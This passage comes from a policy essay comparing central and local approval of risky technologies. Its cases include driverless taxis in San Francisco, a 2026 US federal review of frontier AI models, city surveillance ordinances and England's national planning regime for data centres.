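- a new medical specialty responsible for clinical AI, with separate oversight of its work
- clear rules on who is liable when a tool contributes to harm
- shared data for testing
- registers of which patients have been exposed to which tools
- public involvement, especially of groups that the tools may serve badly.

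The separate oversight is essential because a hospital that has already paid for a triage tool has an incentive to conclude that it works. Cardiff's council had a similar conflict of interest over the land for its data centre. The proposal also acknowledges that it moves work without reducing it, and the night clinic is unlikely to have a clinical AI department to do that work.

The triage tool would probably still need national review under this plan, because ranking an emergency patient too low could be fatal. But the sepsis results suggest that national review should cover what is the same everywhere, such as how the developer built and tested the tool. Each hospital would then have to set its own threshold and show, with pooled data if necessary, that the tool works on its patients.

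### Driverless taxis in San Francisco

In California, two state bodies approve driverless taxis. The Department of Motor Vehicles permits the cars, and the Public Utilities Commission permits companies to carry passengers. Cities can comment but can't block approval.

In 2023, the driverless car companies Cruise and Waymo asked the commission to let them charge for rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. The city's fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, told commissioners that her department had recorded 55 cases that year of driverless cars interfering with its work. Cars had blocked fire engines and driven into emergency scenes. In one case, firefighters broke a car's window to stop it from running over their hoses. City transport officials reported that cars had stopped in the street for no clear reason and held up buses. The city asked for a gradual expansion with more reporting.

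These reports are a good example of what Hayek meant. The state's data centred on collisions, so it could miss a car that stopped in front of a fire engine without hitting anything. The commission, the central body in this case, heard the reports but still approved both applications on 10 August, by 3 votes to 1.

A week later, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine on its way to an emergency, and the DMV told the company to halve its fleet. On 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024.

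The October crash only partly vindicates the city. Its officials had warned about cars blocking streets and emergency scenes, but neither they nor the state had foreseen a car dragging someone it had just hit. Waymo's record since then suggests that fears about injuries were overstated, at least for that company. Its researchers reported in 2025 that across 56.7 million driverless miles, its cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had on similar roads, and 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. These are Waymo's own comparisons and depend on how it estimated the human rate. If San Francisco could have refused both companies in 2023, it might have kept out Waymo, the safer one, as well.

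But crash rates don't measure the blocked streets that people complained about. In December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo cars stopped at junctions and held up traffic until the company suspended its service.

California has since found a way to use some local knowledge while leaving approval with the state. Under a state law passed in 2024, with its main duties starting in July 2026, emergency officials can tell a company to keep its driverless cars out of an area. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it. This lets a fire officer who knows which street is burning act without first persuading a commission. Police can also issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Britain goes further by requiring local consent for taxi-like driverless services.

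## Who answers for a central approval

San Francisco's fire chief could tell the state commission that driverless cars were blocking fire engines, but the city's residents could do little when the commission approved the cars anyway. California's governor appoints the commissioners to six-year terms, and only about 2% of Californians live in San Francisco.

Five features of an approval system make accountability possible, and an outsider can check for each of them.

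- The approver publishes its criteria before anyone applies.
- It gives written reasons for each decision, including approvals.
- It hears the applicant and the people affected before it decides.
- A court can review the decision and overturn it.
- The people affected can remove the approver, or whoever appointed it.

Suppose a regulator approves the triage tool and the tool ranks sick children too low. Parents who want to challenge the approval need the criteria to show which test the tool should have passed, and the reasons to show what the regulator overlooked. Without these, a court has little to review. An appeal that only the applicant can bring, as in English planning, can't correct a wrongful approval.

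An approver can reasonably lack one of these features. Many countries keep their medicines regulators at a distance from voters so that popular but useless drugs don't win approval. Accountability then depends more on the regulator's reasons and on the courts. Governments disagree about how far to insulate approvers from voters. England, for example, abolished an independent commission for large projects so that elected ministers would decide instead.

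### Why one region counts for less

*Accountability and Decentralisation in Government* (1996), by the economist Paul Seabright, models how centralisation affects voters' power to remove a government. In the model, voters can see whether a government has served them well but can't hold it to an enforceable contract, so their only sanction is to vote it out. Seabright therefore measures accountability to a region by the probability that the region's welfare decides whether the government wins re-election.

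Suppose each region votes to keep a government that has served it well. A region that elects its own government always decides the result. If a central government needs a majority of regions to stay in office, a region decides the result only when the others split evenly. If each of the others is equally likely to vote either way, the probability of an even split is 50% in a country of three regions and about 11% in a country of 51.

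This affects how much work an approver does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that staying in office is worth 10 to an official, and that investigating a case properly costs the official 3 and raises the chance of satisfying the region by 40 percentage points. A local official gains 0.4 × 10 = 4 from investigating, so it is worth the effort. A national official in the three-region country gains only half as much, 2, and doesn't investigate. (If the national post were worth 20, the gain would be 4 again. Centralisation weakens the incentive only if the value of the office doesn't rise enough to make up for it.)

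Seabright weighs this loss against the gains from coordination, since a national government has a reason to count spillovers that a region would ignore. The loss is probably largest for a small region with an unusual interest. When Congress chose Nevada for the country's nuclear waste in 1987, a national majority could anger the state at little political risk.

### Capture can be worse at either level

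An approver that voters can remove may still serve whoever pays for its election campaigns. James Madison argued in 1787 that this kind of problem is worse in small communities, where a few people with a shared interest can more easily take control. Bardhan and Mookherjee (2000) tested this idea with a model in *Capture and Governance at Local and National Levels* and found that it doesn't hold in general.

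In their model, two parties compete for office. Informed voters choose between them on policy, while uninformed voters respond to campaign spending. An interest group gives the parties money in return for favourable policies. It gets more for its money when more voters are uninformed, and it raises more when its members are well organised. Either local or national government can be more open to this influence, depending on how informed its voters are and how well organised the interest group is. A town may have one large employer and no newspaper, but its residents can see a data centre being built. Few voters follow how a national agency tests AI models, and the handful of companies that build those models can concentrate their lobbying on one office.

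The paper concludes that the answer depends on the setting and needs evidence, which is usually ambiguous. For example, one of the three California commissioners who approved the driverless taxis had worked as a lawyer for Cruise, one of the applicants. That could have made him sympathetic to the company, but it also meant he knew the subject.

### The American review of frontier models

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary federal review of frontier models. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directed several agencies to develop a classified test of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

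Officials also had to design a framework with AI developers. Under it, a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help officials choose the "trusted partners" that would get it next. Earlier drafts reportedly allowed 90 days, according to Mondaq. The order states that nothing in this part authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

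Ten days later, the Commerce Department issued the export-control order that led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 for everyone. The order also covered Mythos 5, which shares Fable's underlying model but lacks some of the public version's safeguards. Transformer reported that the order was apparently prompted by Amazon's report of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, and that the decision did not rest on any formal testing process. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) puts the worldwide shutdown at 18 days. Towards the end, the government let Anthropic supply Mythos to some trusted American organisations.

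On 26 June, OpenAI began the limited launch of GPT-5.6 that the government had requested. TechCentral reports that the company gave the authorities details of the partners who got access and warned that this level of government oversight should not become permanent. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, did not object to extensive safety testing but said, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers." On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch.

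The administration finished the framework by the beginning of August. An official confirmed this but gave no details of its contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House would not disclose who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). In September, Altman said OpenAI had submitted its Astra model for review and called the process "productive".

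The framework was still secret on 13 October. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it, including which models it covered and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

Since then, the administration's public activity has centred on a different document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed on 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes four commitments: internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that, at a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. Baker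 Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no enforcement mechanism, though Trump called it "morally binding". The accord makes companies answer to their own boards and to auditors they hire, but it does not make the government's review more accountable.

### The case for early access and secrecy

The administration's reason for the review is security. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as a way to strengthen cybersecurity and protect critical infrastructure. A model that can find unknown flaws in software helps whoever gets it first. If defenders have it for a month, they can repair some of those flaws before attackers can use the same model to find them. The order set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the repairs and lists rural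 hospitals, community banks and local utilities among those that should get help.

There is also a good argument for keeping the test itself secret. Developers could tune their models to published questions, just as companies could with the triage tool's test records, and attackers could learn from a published threshold which abilities officials fear most. But this argument doesn't apply to the rest of the framework. Officials could keep the test questions secret and still disclose who decides, how long a review lasts, how they choose trusted partners and how a company can object.

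Some critics of the process accept that the government needed to act. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It objects that nobody outside government can tell whether the action was legitimate.

### Checking the review

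The public has no criteria to read. CRS's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress, points out that the order does not define a covered frontier model, and Mondaq found no criteria for choosing trusted partners. Large developers may know more than everyone else. Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) reports that the preview of the framework largely left out open-source developers, who publish their models for others to run. These developers could have the most to lose from an unexpected refusal because they can't withdraw a model after publishing its weights.

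Written reasons are missing too. The government cited national security when it acted against Anthropic, but that general ground doesn't explain why Fable was too dangerous on 12 June and safe enough a few weeks later. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither the administration nor the companies have to publish a review's results or even disclose that it took place.

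Developers can make their case to officials, but only informally. OpenAI previewed its plans and models for officials before the launch. Anthropic did most of its arguing after complying with the June order. The developers' customers, including the businesses and foreign users who lost access, had no formal opportunity to object.

A court challenge would be difficult. A company that agrees to a voluntary request has no order to contest, and Executive Order 14409 includes the standard clause that it creates no enforceable rights. The export controls on Anthropic were an order, but their legal basis looks weak. American rules can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. But according to an essay in the Harvard Law Review, the Commerce Department has not counted potential access to outputs that don't exist yet as a release. In May 2025, the Trump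 administration rescinded a Biden-era rule that would have created a control category for model weights.

Even so, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most of these decisions from the usual law on court review of federal agencies, although companies can still bring constitutional claims. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that the restrictions on both companies ended within weeks through informal negotiation. Negotiating was probably the quickest way for Anthropic to get its models back, but it left the next developer with no ruling to rely on.

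Voters can remove a president who is eligible to run again, but the Constitution bars Trump from a third term. In November, voters gave Democrats at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, and more than half of those in an exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The new majorities can subpoena officials and make them explain the June decisions. The foreign nationals whom the Commerce Department barred from Fable cannot vote in US elections.

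These gaps explain why critics with different politics call the review a licence in effect. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the American think tank FAI, described it in June as a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that a mandatory scheme would have needed a basis in statute, and that a voluntary one lets the White House and a few large companies control the market together. It also points out that the 30 days come before the model's release to trusted partners, not its release to the public. The order sets no limit on how long the partners can have exclusive access.

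Nobody has shown that the critics' worst cases have happened. The Center for American Progress, for example, imagines officials giving one political party early access to a model before an election and denying it to the other. Under the current rules, this could happen without anyone finding out.

### The evaluators on the sidelines

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models, seems to have examined Anthropic's model only days before the shutdown. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, CAISI's findings apparently had little influence, and the outcome resulted from a struggle among people with access to the president, including the White House chief of staff, the Treasury secretary, the former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders. The commerce secretary, whose department formally made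 the decision, appears to have mattered less.

The administration had already weakened the office. In April, the White House removed the office's new head, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. In June, the administration stopped the office from publishing its assessments of models. Outsiders could have compared the decisions with those assessments, or with Britain's separate tests of the same models if more detail about them had been available.

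This account relies partly on unnamed sources, and later reports described CAISI's part in the new framework as "crucial". But if the account is broadly right, the June decisions were made under conditions close to those in which Bardhan and Mookherjee's model predicts capture at the national level. A few well-organised companies had access to the people deciding, and voters knew very little about the decisions.

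### Proposals for a legal basis

Conner wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, with safeguards that would apply whichever law the president used. The government would have to disclose the restriction, the company could challenge it in court, and Congress might be able to override it. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would let the government go beyond published safety standards only to meet an imminent threat, and a court would promptly review what it had done.

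American law has a precedent for combining prior approval with quick access to a judge. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's system for approving films. It held that the censor must prove that a film is unprotected speech, and that the exhibitor must be able to get a prompt court ruling. Courts have not settled whether releasing an AI model counts as speech, but Congress could write similar rules into a licensing law either way.

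On 30 November, the head of Anthropic proposed a broader law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which sets out five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, limits on using AI to build better AI, and a pace of development that safety work can match. Government agencies or licensed third parties would carry out the tests, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). The government could block a model's training or deployment if its capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. States could set stricter rules, and companies would remain liable for harm even if they complied.

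Publishing those limits in law would supply the criteria that the current review lacks. But Amodei's company, Anthropic, would be one of the main applicants, and it has lobbied for something different. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told followers that the only federal bill Anthropic had supported did not attempt what the essay describes. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that this draft would have let the government block a model only if it posed imminent catastrophic harm. Ramzanali and Lenhart say Anthropic has since promised to rewrite parts of it.

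In Congress, the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful systems, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). This would at least replace a voluntary power with an openly mandatory one. Representative Pramila Jayapal's plan goes furthest, requiring federal approval before any high-risk system is released. A council of state attorneys general from both parties would advise the new licensing authority (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*, 2026). The council would give states a voice in the national decision but no power to overturn it.

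The president could veto any of these. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects that legislation will need to survive a veto from an administration that prefers light regulation. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house, and the Democrats are well short of that in both.

### When a city council has to vote

About two dozen American cities and counties require their elected representatives to vote before the police acquire surveillance technology. Oakland, California, adopted its ordinance in 2018, after a dispute over a camera and sensor hub that the city had planned with federal security grants. Many residents learned what the hub could do only when the project was well under way. The ordinance now sets out these steps:

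1. The police notify a privacy commission of local residents before they seek funding for a new technology.
2. They write an impact report, which covers what the technology does, what it costs and how it could affect civil liberties, and a policy on who may use it and how long they may keep the data.
3. The commission discusses both documents in public and recommends approval, changes or refusal.
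4. The council votes in public. To approve, it must find that the benefits outweigh the costs and that no less intrusive option would work as well.
5. The police report each year on how they used the technology, and the council can change or withdraw its permission.

The police can use unapproved technology in an emergency but must report it afterwards. Residents can sue if the city breaks the ordinance. On paper, the process has all five features of accountability. Other cities' ordinances differ, especially on the right to sue.

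The best-known cases suggest that councils usually approve, sometimes with conditions, though there seems to be no reliable count of how often they refuse. In September 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 7 to 4 to let police watch private security cameras live. The board limited most live viewing to 24 hours at a time and made the permission expire after 15 months. In 2023, San Diego's council approved a network of streetlight cameras and number-plate readers, although the city's privacy board had recommended against it.

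Councils can also change their minds. Cambridge, Massachusetts, approved number-plate readers in early 2025, but its council voted that October to pause them over concerns about who could get the data. Cambridge ended the contract in December after discovering that the supplier had installed two cameras without the city's knowledge.

Police do not always comply with local approval rules. During protests in 2020, San Francisco police watched a business district's network of more than 300 cameras for about a week without the board's approval. Activists sued, but a judge ruled for the city in 2022 because the police had used the same network before the ordinance took effect. The city also bans its police from using facial recognition, yet the Washington Post reported in 2024 that they had asked other forces to run at least five searches for them, none of which produced a match. In New Orleans,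 where the council allows only limited use of facial recognition, the same newspaper found in 2025 that police had for two years received automatic alerts from a private network of face-matching cameras.

Some gaps come from misunderstanding rather than evasion. *Municipal Surveillance Regulation and Algorithmic Accountability* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2019), a study of Seattle's ordinance, found that city staff sometimes didn't recognise that a technology under review relied on algorithms or machine learning. A council won't know to ask about a system's error rate if nobody has told it that the system makes predictions.

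The work can also overwhelm a city. San Diego's ordinance covered so many tools already in use that the council extended the deadline for reviewing them by three years, then narrowed the ordinance in 2024. In March 2024, San Francisco's voters passed a measure that lets police try out a new surveillance technology for up to a year before the board approves a policy for it. The voters were entitled to loosen the rules, but the people police film most often may be a minority of the electorate.

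## Speed and responsiveness: England's national approval of large projects

San Francisco's voters saved the police time by letting them try out new technology before the board approves it. Britain addressed slow decisions on airports and power stations with the Planning Act 2008, which created a national approval process with a timetable for the largest projects in England and some in Wales. Data centre developers have also been able to apply through it since January 2026.

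### The problem behind the act

Heathrow's owner applied to build a fifth terminal in 1993. The public inquiry opened in 1995, sat for 525 days and ended in 1999, and ministers did not approve the terminal until November 2001. Much of the argument was about whether Britain needed the extra airport capacity, because the government had not settled that beforehand. Ministers, rather than the local council, were already responsible for the decision, so centralisation alone had not made it quick.

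Large projects could also need several permissions under different laws. The Sizewell B nuclear power station, for example, needed consent under a 1909 electricity law as well as planning permission. The 2008 act replaced most of these permissions with a single one, the development consent order. Under the act, ministers were also to set out in advance what the country needed, so that decisions on each project could focus on where and how to build it.

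### From policy statement to court

The National Infrastructure Commission, the government's adviser on infrastructure, reviewed the regime in 2023. Its report, *Delivering net zero, climate resilience and growth*, gives the time limits for each stage after the policy is in place.

1. Ministers publish a national policy statement for a type of infrastructure, such as energy. It explains why the country needs more of it and what tests a project must pass. They consult the public and put the draft before Parliament.
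2. The developer designs the project, collects environmental data and consults local people and official bodies. This stage has no time limit.
3. The Planning Inspectorate, a national agency, has 28 days to decide whether the application is good enough to examine.
4. Members of the public register to take part, and the Inspectorate appoints examiners. This usually takes three months, though the law sets no limit.
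5. The examiners have up to six months to question the developer, the objectors and the councils.
6. They then have three months to send the minister a recommendation.
7. The minister has three months to decide.
8. Opponents have six weeks to ask a court to review the decision.

An application that keeps to this timetable gets a decision about 16 months after the developer submits it. But the last deadline is weak, because a minister can extend it by making a statement to Parliament, and the application is not automatically approved if the minister misses it.

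The policy statement saves time by ruling out some arguments. Residents can tell the examiners that a power line would spoil their valley, but arguing that the country doesn't need power lines won't help them. They could have made that argument when ministers consulted on the statement, perhaps years earlier, but few people respond to a national consultation before they know that the line will cross their valley.

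### What the local council can do

The examiners invite the affected councils to submit local impact reports, which describe how the project would affect their areas. A council might report that the only road to the site passes a school and is too narrow for construction lorries.

The minister must "have regard" to the council's report, which means considering it, but can still give it little weight. If a policy statement covers the project, the minister must follow that statement unless an exception applies, for example because the harm would outweigh the benefits. The report can therefore change the outcome of a close decision, and it can easily lead to a condition that sends the lorries by another route, but the council can't use it to veto the project.

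This makes the council an adviser rather than an approver. Dessein's model of advice suggests that a council that opposes a project has a reason to exaggerate the harm, and the examiners have a reason to discount its claims. Councils may also lack the staff to write good reports. Some told the National Infrastructure Commission that they had twelve to fourteen nationally significant projects in their areas in a single year.

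### A commission, then ministers again

The 2008 act originally gave decisions to an independent Infrastructure Planning Commission. Ministers would set the policy, and commissioners would apply it to each project without worrying about votes in the constituencies affected. Supporters claimed this would cut decision times from seven years to less than one and save £300 million a year.

Critics objected that voters could not remove the commissioners. David Cameron, then leader of the opposition, called the commission "almost entirely divorced from the processes of democracy". After he became prime minister, the Localism Act 2011 abolished it from April 2012. The Planning Inspectorate took over the examinations, and ministers took over the decisions. The act also let the House of Commons reject a policy statement.

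Returning decisions to ministers made the timetable up to three months longer. The commissioners would have had three months after an examination to decide, whereas now the examiners have three months to make a recommendation and the minister has another three to act on it. That seems a small delay to accept in return for a decision-maker whom voters can remove. Nobody can say whether the commission would have been quicker in practice, because it had barely started. It began accepting applications in March 2010 and had received two by December, one of which it rejected as badly prepared.

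### Why decisions slowed down

The National Infrastructure Commission found that the average time from the start of preparation to consent rose from 2.6 years for projects in the early years to 4.2 years by the time of its review.

Some of this increase is probably a statistical effect. The new system opened in October 2009, so a project approved by the end of 2012 could not have spent much more than three years in it. The early average therefore left out slow projects that were still waiting. But the UK Government's action plan, *Nationally Significant Infrastructure* (2023), acknowledged that the process had become slower as the number and complexity of cases grew.

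Most of the extra time came before the statutory timetable began. Preparation took more than two years on average, almost as long as the whole process had taken in 2012. Adding the 16 months allowed for the statutory stages gives roughly three and a half years, so projects probably also overran the timetable by several months. The overruns seem to have happened mainly at the minister's stage, since examinations largely kept to their six months.

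A deadline for examining projects can shift delay to a later stage, as happened with five offshore wind farms examined between 2018 and 2021. All five needed plans to compensate for similar environmental harm, including harm to the same species of seabird. The examiners finished more or less on time but did not have enough evidence to recommend approval. Ministers then spent almost two and a half years in total collecting the missing information, an average of about six months per wind farm.

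The National Infrastructure Commission put much of the blame on old policy statements. Ministers had issued the main ones between 2011 and 2014 and meant to review them every five years, but by 2023 they had not completed any reviews. Britain had meanwhile adopted a legal target of net zero emissions, and the statements did not explain how a new road or gas plant fitted with it. Examiners had to interpret the policy as well as apply it. Developers weren't sure how much consultation or evidence would be enough, so they produced more of both.

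Objectors raised the same uncertainties in court. In the years before the review, the share of projects facing judicial review rose from a long-term average of 10% to 58%. At least five of the cases concerned whether the country needed the project, a question the policy statements were supposed to settle. In another six, objectors argued that the decision had ignored alternatives.

The evidence for this explanation comes largely from interviews with developers, planners and lawyers, and the Commission did not compare similar projects with and without an up-to-date statement. Objectors had also become more experienced, and online crowdfunding had made it easier for them to pay for a court case. But the explanation fits the timing of the delays, because unclear policy should slow preparation most, and most of the extra time was spent on preparation.

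### Faster than a council?

Solar farms offer a rough comparison between local and national approval. When the Commission reported, a solar farm of up to 50 megawatts needed permission from the local council, which could take less than a year. A larger one needed national consent, which could take four or five years. Developers told the Commission that the national route wasn't worth the cost for anything under 200 megawatts, so they built few solar farms between 50 and 200 megawatts. Larger projects raise more issues, but a farm just over the 50-megawatt threshold is hardly more complicated than one just under it.

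Onshore wind suggests the opposite conclusion, because a council's speed doesn't help a developer whose project it refuses. In 2016 the government moved decisions on wind farms from the national regime back to councils, and installations in England fell by more than 80% by 2022. The change of approver can't explain all of this fall, because the government also tightened national planning policy on wind farms at the same time and closed its main subsidy scheme to new ones.

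So a council that supports a project can probably approve it faster than the national regime can, and the national regime is more useful to a developer that expects a council to refuse. At the end of 2025 the government brought large onshore wind farms back into the regime and raised the threshold for solar farms to 100 megawatts.

### The 2025 reforms

The Planning and Infrastructure Act 2025 is meant to shorten both the preparation before an application and the aftermath of a decision. It removes the developer's statutory duty to consult before applying. Hogan Lovells' *UK infrastructure planning summer roundup* (2025), written while the bill was before Parliament, explains that developers were tempted to "gold-plate" their consultations to protect themselves in court. Developers can still consult voluntarily, and it is sensible to do so, because otherwise they may first hear about the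 narrow road during a six-month examination, when redesigning the site is much harder.

The act also requires ministers to update policy statements at least every five years, as the National Infrastructure Commission had recommended, and lets them make some smaller changes through a quicker procedure. It stops objectors from appealing if a High Court judge finds their case totally without merit. It also lets ministers direct a project out of the national regime, so a developer can ask to use the local route if that looks faster. TLT's *Data centres can be NSIPs after a record DCO year* (2026) notes that, once this power is in force, no type of project will always have to use the national regime.

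Ministers now revise their policies more quickly. They updated the energy statements again in January 2026, and Mondaq's *Updated Energy NPS* (2026) reports that the new versions strengthen the presumption in favour of low-carbon projects. A forthcoming national plan for the electricity network should establish the need for particular power lines, so examiners don't have to reconsider it each time.

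It is too early to tell whether the reforms have shortened the process. TLT counts 24 consents in 2025, beating the previous record of 19 in 2022, but more approvals could reflect more applications. The government now wants consent to take 12 months instead of about 18, according to WilmerHale's *Data Centers In The UK* (2026). The 18 months presumably excludes preparation, since preparation alone was taking more than two years when the Commission reported.

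### How data centres enter the national regime

Most data centre applications in England still go to the local council. Since 8 January 2026, a developer has been able to ask the housing secretary to treat its project as nationally significant instead. WilmerHale notes that the housing secretary decides case by case, without a fixed size threshold.

The first project to enter the national process was at Wapseys Wood, a landfill site in Buckinghamshire, where a company wants to build three data centre buildings with a combined load of about 300 megawatts. The company asked for the project to be considered nationally on 21 January 2026, and the minister agreed on 16 March, less than eight weeks later. The Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *Section 35 Direction Wapseys Wood* (2026) cites the project's importance to the economy and its effects beyond one council's area.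 The developer also planned an energy centre next door that already needed national consent, and a single application could cover both. The minister's decision settled only who would consider the project, and the developer still had to apply for consent.

The council lost the power to refuse the project, but it can still submit its report, and residents can take part in the examination. The campaign group Foxglove therefore went too far when it complained in Computer Weekly's *Bucks landfill datacentre first to get Nationally Significant status* (2026) that ministers might push the project through without local people having any say.

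Foxglove had a better point about the missing policy, since ministers had opened the national route to data centres before publishing even a draft policy statement for them. According to Parallel Parliament's *Infrastructure Planning (Business or Commercial Projects) (Amendment) Regulations Debate* (2025), the government had told the House of Lords that if the gap was long, it would consider data centres under the general rule for projects without a statement, under which ministers weigh whatever they consider important and relevant. The gap lasted more than nine months, and by the time it ended ministers had admitted at least one more project, at Dartford in Kent.

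The draft statement finally appeared at the end of October 2026, and the consultation runs until 8 January 2027. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026) reports that the draft proposes a "presumption of consent", under which ministers would be unlikely to refuse a data centre because of harm that remains after the developer has done what it can to reduce it, except in exceptional circumstances. The firm adds that the final statement could also influence councils' decisions on smaller projects.

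### When ministers overrule a refusal

Ministers were approving data centres on appeal before the national route opened. Between December 2024 and July 2025, they decided three appeals about large data centres in the green belt, the protected land around cities, and granted permission for all three. Jones Day's *Data Centres One of the Winners as the English Planning System Adapts* (2025) calls this an "unmistakable interventionist trend".

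The third permission was for the Woodlands data centre at Iver, where the government later admitted its mistake. Buckinghamshire Council refused the first version in September 2022, and a minister in the previous government dismissed the developer's appeal in October 2023. The developer submitted a slightly larger version in March 2024, and the council refused it in June, Computer Weekly reports. Ministers took over the new appeal in October. The inquiry lasted only from 11 to 18 December, but the minister did not approve the project until 9 July 2025.

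The developer of a much smaller data centre near Brick Lane in London had a similar wait. The inquiry ended on 31 October 2025, and ministers approved the project on 29 July 2026, according to SmarterArticles' *Fifteen Jobs on Brick Lane* (2026). The data centre will use about three megawatts, a hundredth of the load planned at Wapseys Wood. Inquiries have become far shorter than Heathrow's, but in both these cases the developer then waited more than six months for a minister's decision. Neither appeal came under the 2008 act, which sets a three-month limit.

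The mistake at Iver began with the local council. Computer Weekly's *UK government datacentre planning decisions queried over environmental oversight admission* (2026) reports that the council accepted the developer's assurances about energy and water and decided that the project needed no environmental assessment. The Planning Inspectorate agreed, and ministers then granted permission without making all of the promised measures binding. Ministers first argued that this could wait until the detailed plans were approved, but a Supreme Court ruling in another case led them to drop that argument, as Local Government Lawyer's *Government concedes judicial review over “serious logical error” in data centre approval* (2026) explains. The government did not concede the campaigners' other arguments, including that the assessment should cover emissions from running the computers.

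The government said the court should quash the permission, but the developer kept defending it. The case ended in a settlement in April 2026, when the developer accepted that its environmental measures had to be binding through a contract with the council, according to Foxglove's *Government concedes Woodlands data centre case!* (2026). Foxglove, which brought the case with the charity Global Action Plan, regards this as a precedent for other data centres. Local residents were less pleased because they still expected the data centre to be built. The dispute lasted nine months from the minister's approval, longer than the inquiry and the minister's deliberations combined.

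Buckinghamshire Council has since approved a large data centre itself. In October 2026 it gave Amazon permission for an 18-acre site near the M25 motorway with 27 backup generators, and Amazon will pay £600,000 to offset the air pollution (Udinmwen, 2026, *Amazon gets green light to build huge tech hub near M25*). Ministers' power to overrule refusals can affect decisions that never reach them, because a council that expects to lose an appeal has good reason to approve a project and bargain over the conditions. That may not explain this approval, since the council may simply have thought this a better project.

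Faster permission may not get many data centres built sooner. Legal 500's *Power For A Promise* (2026) identifies electricity as the main constraint. Microsoft withdrew from a £2 billion data centre in Essex in October 2026, reportedly after the local network operator warned that enough power might not arrive until the early to mid-2030s.

### Deadlines for systems that change in months

The 2008 act works best when the approver can set its criteria before applications arrive. A medical regulator could probably do this for the triage tool. It could publish maximum rates of missed emergencies and promise a decision within six months. Those limits would still make sense if the company replaced the underlying model, because a missed emergency is equally dangerous with any model.

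Criteria for frontier models would be harder to settle in advance. A policy statement would have to specify which capabilities are dangerous and which safeguards are good enough. OpenAI got official clearance for one model in July 2026 and had submitted another for review by September. Even at one new model every three months, a developer would release twenty in the five years that British ministers now have to update a policy statement.

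Without criteria for what counts as safe, examiners can still meet a deadline, but they will probably leave the hard question to a minister, as the wind farm examiners did. Applicants may also do more of their waiting before the time limit begins to run. Chinese developers already go through repeated rounds of testing before officials accept their files.

A regulator could keep the general standard fixed and update the tests more often, so that they keep up with new facts. For example, the law could say that a model must not give an amateur substantial help in attacking a power grid, and the regulator could revise the test questions every few months. But a developer that began training a model in January would not know which test it had to pass in June, and providing that kind of certainty was a main purpose of the policy statements.

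Approvals that fix too many details also go out of date. The developers of the Galloper offshore wind farm had consent for foundations 7 metres wide but needed slightly wider ones, still under 7.5 metres. They had to apply for an amendment, and without it the project would have been financially unviable. An AI developer with an equally detailed approval might have to go back to the regulator every time it retrained its model.

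## One approver or several: wrong approvals, wrong refusals and correction

Three public bodies considered the data centre at Iver, and each either let it go ahead without an environmental assessment or refused it for other reasons. More approvers should catch more mistakes, but how many more depends on whether one refusal can stop a project and whether the approvers check different things.

### Everyone must agree, or anyone will do

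Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compared two ways of combining reviewers who sometimes approve bad projects or refuse good ones. In what they call a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every reviewer approves it, while in a polyarchy one approval is enough.

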